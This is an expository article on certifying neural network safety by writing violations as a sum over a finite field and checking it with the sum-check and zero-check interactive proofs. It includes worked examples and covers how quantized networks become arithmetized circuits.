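# Writing neural network safety as a sum over a finite field: can an interactive proof certify that no input causes a violation?

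## What does it mean to write neural network safety as a counting problem?

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. Testing checks only a sample of inputs, so it can miss rare faults. This matters most when a rare fault can hurt someone, as in a network that helps steer an aircraft. But even a small network accepts far more inputs than any computer can try. One way around this, borrowed from theoretical computer science, is to count the inputs on which the network behaves unacceptably, and to have a powerful but untrusted computer prove to a much weaker one that the count is zero.

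### The network and the claim

A feedforward neural network is a function that works in layers. Each unit takes the numbers coming out of the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. The verification literature mostly deals with the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by 0:

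$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0,t).$$

The network has no loops, so one run takes a fixed and fairly small number of steps. A network that sorts inputs into classes often ends with softmax, a function that uses exponentials to turn the final scores into probabilities. The class with the largest probability is the network's answer.

Nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that people can instead state a narrower claim, that every input in a given set produces an output of a given kind. The region is the set of inputs that the claim covers, and the bad outputs are the ones it forbids. Choosing the region and the bad outputs well is hard, and Albarghouthi thinks it is harder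 than the verification itself, but a proof is only as useful as that choice.

His worked example is local robustness. It starts with a picture $x_0$ of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection. The picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The region contains every picture in which each pixel is within ε = 0.1 of its counterpart in $x_0$. An output is bad if it gives the picture a different label from $x_0$. If pixels come in 256 grey levels, as in the usual file format, each has at least 26 permitted values, so the region holds more than $10^{1100}$ pictures.

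The violation indicator $V(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in the region and the network's output on $x$ is bad, and 0 otherwise. A universal property is a claim about every input in the region, and it holds exactly when $V(x) = 0$ for all $x$.

For example, suppose a network takes two whole-number inputs from 0 to 3. Its hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and its output is their sum, which equals $|x_1 - x_2|$. The safety property requires the output to be less than 3. Of the 16 possible inputs, only (0, 3) and (3, 0) violate it, so $V$ is 1 on those two and 0 on the other fourteen. If we restrict both inputs to at most 2, $V$ is 0 everywhere and the property holds.

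### Why safety is harder to show than its absence

Suppose someone claims that a network is unsafe in this sense. They can hand over a single picture, and anyone can run the network on it and see the wrong label. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) puts this in its barest form for networks with 0/1 inputs: a certificate of failure is simply an input on which the rule fails. (With real-valued inputs one also has to know that some offending input has a manageable number of digits, a gap in an early proof that Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, had to close.)

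No single picture can prove that the network is safe. A million test runs without a violation still leave almost all of the region untested, and an attacker looking for a bad input will not search at random.

In complexity theory, the question "does some input violate the property?" belongs to the class NP, and "does every input satisfy the property?" belongs to coNP. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check feasibly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. The encyclopedia article *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the usual convention that a method is feasible if its number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input.

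Both questions are also complete for their classes, so a feasible method for either would yield a feasible method for everything in its class. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves completeness even for ReLU networks four units wide, with a single number between 0 and 1 as input, provided the networks are allowed to be deep.

Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP and coNP are different classes. If they are right, a coNP-complete question such as whether a network is safe does not, in general, have short, checkable certificates for "yes". This limit applies to the worst case, so a particular network may well have a short safety proof, such as a list of bounds on its intermediate values that hold across the whole region.

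Existing tools use search to decide whether a property holds for every input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that complete verification tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify such properties, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) mentions an annual competition among such tools. Proving that no violation exists can take them longer than finding one. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ran α,β-CROWN on five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft with five inputs and 300 ReLU units per network. The property required that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score when an intruder is far away and much slower (in this system the lowest score wins). On three networks the tool found a violation in about 8 seconds. On the other two it took 74 and 85 seconds to establish that there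 was none. Five networks are a small sample, but the pattern is expected, because a search can stop at the first violation, while a proof that none exists has to cover the whole region. Anyone who distrusts a "safe" verdict must repeat the search or check a record of it, which can be as long as the search was.

### From "none" to "how many"

#P is the class of counting problems that go with NP. Where NP asks whether a certificate exists, #P asks how many there are. Marzari and colleagues gave verification this form and called it #DNN-Verification (DNN for deep neural network): given a network $N$, a condition $P$ on inputs and a condition $Q$ on outputs, compute the number of inputs $x$ for which $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$ both hold. Their $Q$ describes the bad outputs. (Albarghouthi's postcondition describes the good ones, which can trip up anyone who reads the two side by side.) In terms of the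 violation indicator, the number wanted is $\sum_x V(x)$. No term of this sum is negative, so

$$\sum_x V(x) = 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad V(x) = 0 \text{ for every } x.$$

That equivalence is all it takes to turn safety into a counting problem. In the toy network, the sum is 2 over the full region and 0 over the smaller one. For an MNIST image at 8 bits per pixel, the sum runs over all strings of 6,272 bits.

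Counting the inputs that cause a violation seems to make the problem harder. It is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because anyone who knows the count knows whether it is zero. Marzari and colleagues prove that their counting problem is #P-complete, and Bournez and colleagues find the same for ReLU networks three units wide whose inputs come from a certain finite set.

The counting algorithms that Marzari and colleagues built do not help show that the count is zero either, because they were designed to measure how unsafe an unsafe network is. Their exact method uses a verification tool to check whether the region contains a violating input and whether it contains a compliant one. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. On a safe network it stops after the first check, so the verification tool alone has established safety.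 Their approximate method gives an interval that contains the true share of violating inputs with high probability. When they tried it on an ACAS Xu property that they report all 45 networks satisfy, the interval for the first network ran from 0 to 2.26 percent. This is a useful bound on the failure rate, but it is also consistent with a great many violating inputs.

The attraction of counts lies elsewhere. A weak computer can check a claim about a count without counting, provided that it may ask questions.

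### Proof by questioning

An ordinary proof is a text that one person writes and another reads. In an interactive proof, two parties exchange messages over several rounds, and the checker makes random choices. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. No document can settle this for him because he can't see the difference, so he hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. The friend is right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is below one in a million.

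The friend is the prover, who has great computing power and doesn't need to be trusted. The man with the coin is the verifier, who has little computing power and does the checking. The exchange is a proof if it meets two conditions. When the claim is true, an honest prover, meaning one that follows the rules, convinces the verifier. When the claim is false, no prover can get it accepted with more than a small probability, called the soundness error, which the protocol's designer can make as small as needed. This guarantee depends on the prover being unable to predict the verifier's coins, and someone who only reads the transcript afterwards can't be sure that was the case.

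An interactive proof can certify how many inputs on a finite grid violate a safety property. Interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier cover exactly PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, coNP and the counting problems, since a computer can go through the inputs one at a time, keep a running total and reuse the same memory. The count of violating inputs is a sum over the grid, and the sum-check protocol is the interactive proof designed for such sums.

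These protocols compute their sums in a finite field. For a prime number $p$, the field $F_p$ consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p - 1$, and after every addition or multiplication one keeps only the remainder on division by $p$. In $F_7$, 5 + 4 is 2 and 5 × 3 is 1. One can also divide by anything except 0. For example, one third is 5 because 5 × 3 is 1. The arithmetic is exact, and a large $p$ gives the verifier many values to choose its random challenges from, so a cheating prover is unlikely to succeed by luck. However, a count of 7 and a count of 0 are the same number in $F_7$, so either $p$ must exceed any count that could occur or the protocol needs some other safeguard.

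### One run and all runs

A proof that a network is safe is different from a proof that somebody ran it correctly. Suppose a company runs a network on its own servers and sends back a label, and the customer wants proof that the company used the agreed network and did the arithmetic correctly. The claim to prove is "on this input, this network gives this output". It concerns a single trace, the list of intermediate values from one run, and the effort of proving it depends on the length of that run. The claim can be true even when the label is wrong. If the network labels an image of a 7 as a 1, a valid proof of that run certifies that the output was 1.

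A safety proof has to cover every input in the region. Building one from proofs of single runs would take one proof per input, or more than $10^{1100}$ proofs in the MNIST example. The one exception is when the program being run is itself a verification tool, because a proof of that single run supports a claim about the network on every input. That claim rests on the tool's search, however, and involves no counting.

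### What stands in the way

It is still unknown whether anyone can produce a proof by counting for a network in actual use. Theory gives definite answers to parts of the question, but the parts interact, and easing one difficulty can worsen another.

If pixel brightness is a real number, the input region contains infinitely many pictures, and the number of violations may be infinite. Marzari and colleagues assume a finite grid, as fine as the machine can represent, and consider this no limitation in practice. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes the counting problem in terms of volume, the share of the input space on which the network has the property in question. But a single violating point has volume zero, so showing that the violations have zero volume does not prove that there are none. A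 finer grid narrows the gap between these two claims, but each extra bit per input multiplies the number of terms in the sum.

The functions involved are also an obstacle, because protocols of this kind work on polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. ReLU is flat on one side of 0 and sloped on the other, and no polynomial over the real numbers has that shape. Softmax uses exponentials, and $V$ jumps directly from 0 to 1.

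The prover does most of the computation. The verifier may have little to do, but the prover still has to compute the sum. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, the exact counter of Marzari and colleagues took more than three hours on a desktop computer. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. A prover designed for the job might do much better than a general-purpose counter from 2023, but five inputs is still far fewer than 784.

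Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, point out that computers run networks using a fixed number of bits, not over the real numbers. They therefore round after each operation and overflow when a result gets too large. Field arithmetic neither rounds nor overflows. For example, one third is exactly 5 in $F_7$, while a processor stores it as 0.3333 and some more digits. A correct proof about a polynomial over $F_p$ therefore may not establish what the network does on the chip, unless the polynomial reproduces every rounding step.

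## How can a verifier check a sum with exponentially many terms?

Suppose the inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and $g$ is a polynomial in $n$ variables that equals the violation indicator $V$ on all $2^n$ strings. The prover claims that the values of $g$ on those strings add up to $H$, which is 0 for a safe network, but the verifier can't add them up itself.

The verifier could try halving the problem. The prover states the sum over the strings that begin with 0 and the sum over those that begin with 1. The verifier checks that the two add up to $H$, tosses a coin to pick one half, and repeats the procedure on that half until a single string is left, whose value it computes itself. If $H$ is false, at least one of the half-sums must be false. But a cheating prover needs to lie about only one of them, and the coin picks the other one half the time. If only one of the 6,272-bit strings is a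 violating picture, the coin would have to pick the right half 6,272 times in a row for the verifier to catch the lie. *The Sum-Check Protocol* (Kalai, 2025) describes a step of this naive method to explain what the real protocol fixes.

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) found a far better method in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. In the sum-check protocol that grew out of it, the prover sends a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the two half-sums, and the verifier checks its value at a random point of a large field. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false value for either half-sum makes the polynomial wrong at almost every point.

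### The rounds

All arithmetic takes place in $F_p$. Let $d$ be the individual degree of $g$, meaning the highest power to which any single variable appears. In round 1 the prover sends the one-variable polynomial

$$g_1(X) = \sum_{x_2,\dots,x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(X, x_2, \dots, x_n).$$

The polynomial $g_1$ has degree at most $d$, so $d+1$ coefficients are enough to describe it. The verifier checks the degree and that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = H$, then sends the prover a random challenge $r_1$ from $F_p$. The prover must now show that $g(r_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$ sums to $g_1(r_1)$ over the $2^{n-1}$ bit strings $(x_2, \dots, x_n)$. This claim has the same form as the first, with one fewer variable.

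Round $i$ treats the next variable in the same way. The prover sends

$$g_i(X) = \sum_{x_{i+1},\dots,x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, X, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n),$$

and the verifier checks that $g_i(0) + g_i(1) = g_{i-1}(r_{i-1})$ before it draws $r_i$. After round $n$ there is nothing left to sum. The verifier computes $g(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ for itself and accepts if the result equals $g_n(r_n)$.

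### A network with one ReLU unit

For example, a network with two input bits could output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on the other three. If the input region is $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and an output of 1 or more is bad, the network is safe, because the only input with a bad output lies outside the region.

To apply the protocol we need $V$ as a polynomial. On bits, $x_1x_2$ is 1 exactly when the output is bad, and $1 - x_1x_2$ is 1 exactly when the input is in the region. A violation requires both, and multiplication expresses "both", so

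$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2(1 - x_1x_2).$$

Replacing a logical condition with a polynomial in this way is called arithmetization. The polynomial $g$ has individual degree 2, and its sum over the four inputs is 0.

Let $p = 101$. The prover claims that the sum is 0. Since $g(X, 0) = 0$ and $g(X, 1) = X(1 - X)$, the prover first sends the polynomial $X - X^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 are both 0, so they add up to the claimed sum and the first check succeeds. The verifier then draws the challenge 5 and evaluates the polynomial there, which gives $5 - 25 = -20$, or 81 in $F_{101}$.

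The second message is $g(5, Y) = 5Y - 25Y^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and $-20$, which sum to $-20$, or 81 again in $F_{101}$, as the check requires. The verifier draws 7 and evaluates the message there, getting $35 - 1225 = -1190$, which reduces to $-1190 + 12 \cdot 101 = 22$. It then computes $g(5, 7) = 35 \cdot (1 - 35) = -1190$ directly from $g$, gets 22 as well, and accepts.

The verifier never ran the network on any of its four inputs. It evaluated $g$ only at (5, 7), which isn't an input.

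### Why a false claim rarely survives

The proof uses the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable has at most $d$ roots. For each root $a$, we can divide by $X - a$, which lowers the degree by one, so this can happen at most $d$ times. The argument needs a field, so $p$ must be prime. For example, $X^2 - 1$ has four roots modulo 8, namely 1, 3, 5 and 7.

Now suppose that $H$ is false, and write $s_1$ for the polynomial that an honest prover would send in round 1. The values of $s_1$ at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum, which isn't $H$, so sending $s_1$ leads to immediate rejection. The prover must send some other polynomial $g_1$. The difference $g_1 - s_1$ is nonzero and has degree at most $d$, so the random challenge $r_1$ is one of its roots with probability at most $d/p$. If $r_1$ isn't a root, then $g_1(r_1) \ne s_1(r_1)$, and the prover enters round 2 with another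 false claim. The same reasoning applies there, and in each round after it. A prover that never gets a lucky challenge ends with a false claim about the single number $g(r_1, \dots, r_n)$, which the verifier computes and compares. There are $n$ chances to be lucky, each of probability at most $d/p$, so

$$\text{soundness error} \le \frac{n \cdot d}{p}.$$

An honest prover with a true claim always passes, whatever the challenges are.

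To show how a false claim fails, we drop the region condition from the example, so that the safety property covers all four inputs. Now (1, 1) is a violation, $g$ is $x_1x_2$, with individual degree 1, and the true sum is 1. Suppose the prover still claims 0. The honest first message would be $X$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The prover has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 1, say $1 - 2X$, whose values 1 and $-1$ add up to 0, so it passes the verifier's check on the sum. It agrees with $X$ only at 34, because $3 \cdot 34 = 102 = 1$ in $F_{101}$. If the verifier draws 5, the prover is committed to the value $1 - 10 = -9 = 92$, but the true value is 5.

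In round 2 the honest message would be $5Y$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, but the verifier expects 92. So the prover lies again and sends $92Y$, which passes the check and agrees with $5Y$ only at 0. The verifier draws 7. The prover's polynomial gives $92 \cdot 7 = 644 = 38$, but the verifier computes $g(5, 7) = 35$, so it rejects. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) contain a similar case in $F_7$, where a false message passes its round's check and only the last evaluation exposes it.

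This prover would have escaped detection if the first challenge had been 34 or the second had been 0. That happens for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs of challenges, or just under 2 percent. The bound $nd/p$ is slightly higher, at 2/101. Levrat, Medevielle and Nardi (2025), in *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol*, prove the sharper bound $1 - (1 - d/p)^n$, which equals 201/10,201 here and so cannot be improved in general. A 2 percent chance of accepting a false safety claim is far too high for an aircraft, but a larger prime reduces it with little extra computation. With a 128-bit prime, 6,272 variables and individual degree 2, the soundness error is below one in $10^{34}$.

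To catch a cheating prover reliably, the verifier must check the polynomial's degree and must receive the polynomial before revealing the challenge. A polynomial of degree up to 100 can take any values at the 101 points of $F_{101}$, so without the degree check the prover could send one that equals $X$ everywhere except at 1, where it is 0. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, and the verifier would have only one chance in 101 of drawing the point where it is wrong. The order of the messages matters because a prover that knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5 could send $78 + 46X$. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 also add up to 0, and its value at 5 is the true one, so the prover could be honest from then on.

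Even a short argument like this one is worth checking by machine, because published proof systems have contained errors. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, list several, including one that affected the cryptocurrency Zcash, where the public setup data contained extra information that made the system insecure. They formalized sum-check and proved it complete and sound in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small program checks every logical step. Their theorem gives the soundness error as $n$ times the total degree over the size of the field. They note that using the individual degree gives a tighter bound, which in the safe example is 4/101 instead of 8/101. The main assumption they needed was the one about roots. They also had to repair the induction to handle cases that informal accounts omit. For example, fixing one variable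 can make others vanish too, as when $x = 0$ turns $xy$ into the constant 0.

They verified the protocol as a piece of mathematics, so a program that implements it may still contain bugs. The theorem also doesn't establish that $g$ describes the network correctly. *Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean* describes a related project that uses another proof assistant to build larger protocols from small components.

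### When a nonzero count looks like zero

The soundness proof concerns sums in $F_p$, where any multiple of $p$ is 0, so a verified sum of 0 does not by itself show that a network is safe. If a network has exactly 101 violating inputs and $p = 101$, a prover can follow the protocol correctly and convince the verifier that the sum is 0.

The simplest fix is to choose a prime larger than any possible count. Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* takes $p$ larger than $2^n$, and also large enough to keep the soundness error low. For the MNIST example, each field element would then need more than 6,272 bits, about as many as the image. The verifier's work is still polynomial in $n$, but each multiplication takes far more computation than it would with 128-bit numbers.

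The verifier can keep the numbers small by picking the prime at random after the prover has fixed its claim. Suppose the true count is not 0. It is at most $2^{6272}$, and a 128-bit prime is at least $2^{127}$, so at most 49 such primes can divide the count. There are more than $10^{36}$ primes of that length, so the chance of picking one that divides the count is less than one in $10^{34}$. For any other prime, the claim "the sum is 0" is false in $F_p$, and the soundness proof applies. The verifier has to choose the prime itself, because a prover that chose it could count the violations and look for a prime that divides the result.

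### Checking that every term is zero

Safety requires only that every term $V(x)$ be 0, so the verifier doesn't need to count violations. The zero-check gives each term a random weight and uses sum-check to show that the weighted sum is 0.

The verifier draws $n$ random field elements $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, and the string $x$ gets the weight

$$\chi_x(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big( x_i z_i + (1 - x_i)(1 - z_i) \big).$$

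The claim is now that $W(z) = \sum_x g(x)\,\chi_x(z)$ equals 0. As a polynomial in $z$, $W$ has degree at most 1 in each $z_i$. If $z$ is a bit string $b$, the weight $\chi_b(z)$ is 1 and all other weights are 0, so $W(b) = g(b)$. A single violation at $b$ therefore makes $W$ a nonzero polynomial. If $g$ is 0 on every bit string, $W$ is 0 for every $z$.

A nonzero polynomial in several variables can have a great many roots, but they still make up a small share of all points. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which Katz derives from a count of roots, a nonzero polynomial of total degree $D$ is 0 at a random point with probability at most $D/p$. The total degree of $W$ is at most $n$. So if any violation exists, $W(z)$ is 0 by accident with probability at most $n/p$, and otherwise the prover has to defend a false sum. The weights raise the individual degree in $x$ from $d$ to $d + 1$, which brings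 the whole soundness error to at most

$$\frac{n}{p} + \frac{n(d+1)}{p} = \frac{n(d+2)}{p}.$$

A small example shows how the weighted sum differs from a plain count. Let $V$ be 1 on (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and work in $F_3$. The count is 3, which is 0 in this field, so a plain sum-check cannot reveal the violations. The weighted sum is $1 - (1 - z_1)(1 - z_2)$, which is 0 for only two of the nine possible choices of $z$, (0, 0) and (2, 2). With a 128-bit prime in place of 3, the chance that the weighted sum is 0 despite the violations is negligible.

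This suits safety claims better than the count does. The field must be large compared with $n(d+2)$, but the required size does not depend on how many inputs the region contains. The rarity of violations does not matter either, whereas random testing depends almost entirely on it. One bad picture among $10^{1100}$ is enough to make $W$ nonzero, and the bound is the same as for a million bad pictures.

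The zero-check also allows more freedom in the choice of $g$. In a plain sum, terms of 1 and $-1$ cancel, so $g$ has to be a 0/1 indicator or at least take values that can't cancel. With random weights, $g$ only has to be 0 on every compliant input and nonzero modulo $p$ on every violating one. However, a zero-check can't certify any count except zero, so proving that a network fails on exactly twelve inputs requires the plain sum.

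### How far such proofs reach

These results were unexpected because, as Lund and colleagues recall, theorists generally believed that interactive proofs were only slightly more powerful than ordinary proofs and that coNP-complete problems had no interactive proofs. Fortnow had even helped construct an artificial setting where coNP-complete problems provably have none, even though the prover and verifier can both consult an extra source of answers.

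The original protocol verified the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. The permanent is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, and for such a matrix it counts the ways to pair up two groups when only some pairs are allowed. Computing it is #P-complete, so an interactive proof for the permanent yields one for every counting problem in #P. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* dates the e-mail announcement to 13 December 1989. It soon became clear that a verifier could skip the permanent and check the number of satisfying assignments of a logical formula directly, by turning the formula into a polynomial, as in the version set out above.

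On 26 December a message arrived from Adi Shamir with the subject line "IP=PSPACE", where IP stands for the problems that have interactive proofs with a single prover. Shamir had extended the method to formulas with long alternations of "for all" and "there exists". Each "for all" doubles the degree of the polynomial, so he renamed variables often enough to stop the growth. His protocol lets the prover choose the prime. This is safe because the prover must show that a number is not 0, and if the number really is 0, it is 0 modulo every prime. The same choice would be unsafe in a proof of network safety, where the prover must show that a number is 0.

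The equation IP = PSPACE also limits what an interactive proof can establish. For any interactive proof, a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and compute the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. So a problem outside PSPACE has no interactive proof with a single prover, however powerful the prover is. Using two provers who cannot communicate raises the limit considerably, to problems whose certificates may be exponentially long, but the verifier then has to be sure that they don't communicate. Counting violations on a finite grid needs only one prover.

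The number of rounds probably has to grow with $n$. Lund and colleagues point out that if every coNP problem had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, a hierarchy of complexity classes that most theorists believe to be distinct would collapse. Levrat and colleagues reduce the number of rounds to about $\log n$, but their prover's messages are polynomials in many variables, too long for the verifier to read. In practice, the verifier would rely on cryptographic commitments, short strings that bind the prover to a polynomial without writing it out in full.

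### What the polynomial has to be like

The protocol makes two demands on $g$, and they pull against each other.

The degree in each variable has to be low, mainly to limit how much the prover sends. With a degree of a billion, the prover would have to send a billion coefficients in each round, although the soundness error would still be tiny with a 128-bit prime. For a logical formula, the degree is manageable. "Not $a$" becomes $1 - a$, "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a + b - ab$, so the degree in a variable is at most the number of times it occurs in the formula. But if a computation reuses its intermediate results, the degree can double with every layer and reach a billion after thirty layers.

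The verifier must also evaluate $g$ at the random point $(r_1, \dots, r_n)$. Katz remarks that it needs nothing else from $g$ except bounds on the degrees. The verifier can't get this value by running the network, because the point is almost certainly outside $\{0,1\}^n$, where the network has no output. It needs a formula for $g$ that is defined over the whole field and short enough to compute.

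Every function on bit strings has exactly one multilinear extension, a polynomial of individual degree at most 1 that agrees with the function on every bit string. This extension meets the first demand perfectly, but for $V$ it is the weighted sum $W$ from the zero-check, whose definition has $2^n$ terms. If the verifier could evaluate $W$ quickly at a random point, it could learn whether the network is safe without any prover, by checking whether the result is 0. In the safe example, $W$ is the zero polynomial, and anyone who knows this already knows that the property holds.

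So $g$ should have a somewhat higher degree than the minimum if that gives it a formula the verifier can compute without knowing the answer. The polynomial $x_1x_2(1 - x_1x_2)$ has such a formula, with degree 2 in each variable, but it was easy to find because the network has only one ReLU unit and two input bits.

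## Can a quantized network's safety be written as such a sum?

A quantized network's safety can, in principle, be written as such a sum. The network stores its inputs, weights and intermediate values in a fixed number of bits, so it turns one string of bits into another, and logic gates can compute any such function. The hard part is converting the gates into a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at a random point and whose sum is still the number of violations. A polynomial with one extra variable for every gate works, although two natural candidates fail.

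### From layers to gates

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, spell out what one unit of such a network does. It receives whole numbers $x_j$, has whole-number weights and a bias, and computes

$$x_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i, \qquad x_i'' = \lfloor x_i' \cdot 2^{-k_i} \rfloor, \qquad y_i = \max\{0, \min\{2^{N_i}-1,\; x_i''\}\}.$$

The unit adds up the products exactly, drops the last $k_i$ bits of the total, and clamps the result to the range from 0 to $2^{N_i}-1$, as a ReLU with an upper limit would.

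Gates can do all of this. The simplest adding circuit, a half adder, takes two bits $a$ and $b$ and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. The sum bit is $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, and the carry bit is $a$ AND $b$. Longer additions chain such steps together, and multiplication adds shifted copies of one number, as in long multiplication. Rounding down needs no gates because it only ignores the last few wires, while clamping needs a comparison.

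The safety property also becomes gates. For local robustness, some gates test whether each pixel is close enough to its counterpart in $x_0$, others test whether a wrong label gets the highest score, and a final AND combines the two tests. The result is one Boolean circuit with $n$ input bits and $s$ gates that outputs $V(x)$. It reproduces every rounding and clamping step, so it is exact on bit strings.

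Verification tools already build circuits like this one. Henzinger and colleagues passed their networks to Boolector, a solver for formulas about fixed-width numbers. When its faster heuristics fail, Boolector breaks the numbers into single bits and searches for bit values that cause a violation.

### The multilinear extension gives away the count

A verifier that could evaluate the multilinear extension $W$ of $V$ would not only have no need of a prover, but could even read off the exact number of violations. Each weight $\chi_x(z)$ in $W(z)$ is a product of $n$ factors, each equal to $z_i$ or $1 - z_i$. At the point where every $z_i$ is 1/2, all these factors are 1/2, so every input gets the same weight:

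$$W\big(\tfrac12, \dots, \tfrac12\big) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_x V(x).$$

Multiplying by $2^n$ gives the count. In $F_p$, with $p$ odd, one half is $(p+1)/2$, which is 51 in $F_{101}$. In the earlier example of an unsafe network, $W$ is $x_1x_2$. Multiplying its value at (51, 51) by 4 gives 10,404, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, matching the network's one violation.

*Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) proves this identity for counts smaller than the size of the field. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) states the general version, in which the count is correct up to a multiple of $p$. So evaluating $W$ at this one point in a large enough field is as hard as counting. For networks, this is #P-hard, because the proof by Marzari and colleagues turns a logical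 formula into a network with exactly as many violations as the formula has satisfying assignments.

The verifier only needs $W$ at random points, but a standard argument shows that computing these values is no easier than counting violations. Let $h$ be the point whose coordinates are all 1/2, and let $v$ be a random direction. Along the line $h + tv$, $W$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so its values at $t = 1, \dots, n+1$ determine its value at $t = 0$, which gives the count. Each of those $n+1$ points is individually uniformly random, so a fast method that worked at nearly all points would also give a fast way to count violations.

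### Nesting the gates makes the degree explode

We can also translate the circuit gate by gate, using the same polynomials for AND and NOT as in a logical formula and $a + b - 2ab$ for XOR. We substitute each gate's polynomial into the polynomials of the gates that take its output as input, until only input variables are left. The verifier can evaluate the result at any point by working through the circuit once, in about $s$ steps.

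But the degree can grow exponentially with the depth of the circuit. Suppose we feed $x_1$ and $x_2$ into a half adder, feed both of its outputs into a second half adder, and so on. The first half adder outputs $x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which have degree 1 in $x_1$. The carry of the second is their product, which has degree 2, and the degree doubles again at each later step. After 31 half adders it is $2^{30}$, about a billion. The polynomial keeps these high powers even though, on bits, the sum and carry are never both 1, so every carry after the first is 0.

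The degree of a gate in any input variable is at most the sum of the degrees of the two wires it reads. The individual degree of a circuit is therefore at most $2^D$, where the depth $D$ is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Even neural networks with few layers are deep circuits. Henzinger and colleagues tested a digit classifier that takes 784 pixels and has layers of 64, 32 and 10 units. Adding the products of weights and inputs in pairs takes 10 levels of adders in the first layer, 6 in the second and 5 in the third. If each adder were only three gates deep, these 21 levels would give a bound of $2^{63}$. The true degree may be lower, but the protocol needs a bound that the verifier can check.

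One remedy is to lower the degree after each operation. For bits, $x^2 = x$, so we can replace every power of $x$ with $x$ without changing any value on bit strings. Couillard and colleagues do this for every variable after every AND or OR gate, which keeps the polynomials at degree 2 or less. The fully reduced polynomial is the multilinear extension again, so the verifier can't evaluate it alone. Instead it works back through the circuit from the prover's claim about the output gate, one operation at a time, and checks each reduction with a random challenge. With $n$ inputs and $s$ gates, there can be up to $ns$ reductions.

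### One extra variable per gate

A simpler way to keep the degree low is to avoid substituting gates into each other at all. We give every gate its own 0/1 variable $w$, which stands for the gate's output, and write a small polynomial that checks that one gate. For an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ it is

$$E(w, a, b) = 1 - w - ab + 2abw.$$

This equals $w \cdot ab + (1-w)(1-ab)$, so on bits it is 1 if $w$ is the correct output and 0 if it isn't. The same pattern works for every other gate, with the gate's own polynomial in place of $ab$. For a NOT gate it gives $w + a - 2aw$.

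Now number the gates so that each one reads only inputs and earlier gates, and let gate $s$ produce the final answer $V(x)$. The polynomial for the whole circuit is

$$g(x, w) = w_s \prod_{i=1}^{s} E_i,$$

where $E_i$ checks gate $i$. We claim that the sum of $g$ over all bit strings $x$ and $w$ is exactly the number of violations.

To prove it, fix an input $x$. The first gate reads only input bits, so $E_1$ is 1 for exactly one value of $w_1$. Once $w_1$ has that value, $E_2$ is 1 for exactly one value of $w_2$, and so on down the list. So exactly one string $w$ makes every factor 1, namely the trace of the circuit on $x$, and for every other string some factor is 0. At the trace, $g$ equals $w_s$, which is $V(x)$. The strings $w$ together therefore contribute $V(x)$ for each $x$, and

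$$\sum_{x,w} g(x, w) = \sum_x V(x).$$

The uniqueness of the trace is essential here. If some inputs had two valid traces, a violation among them would count twice.

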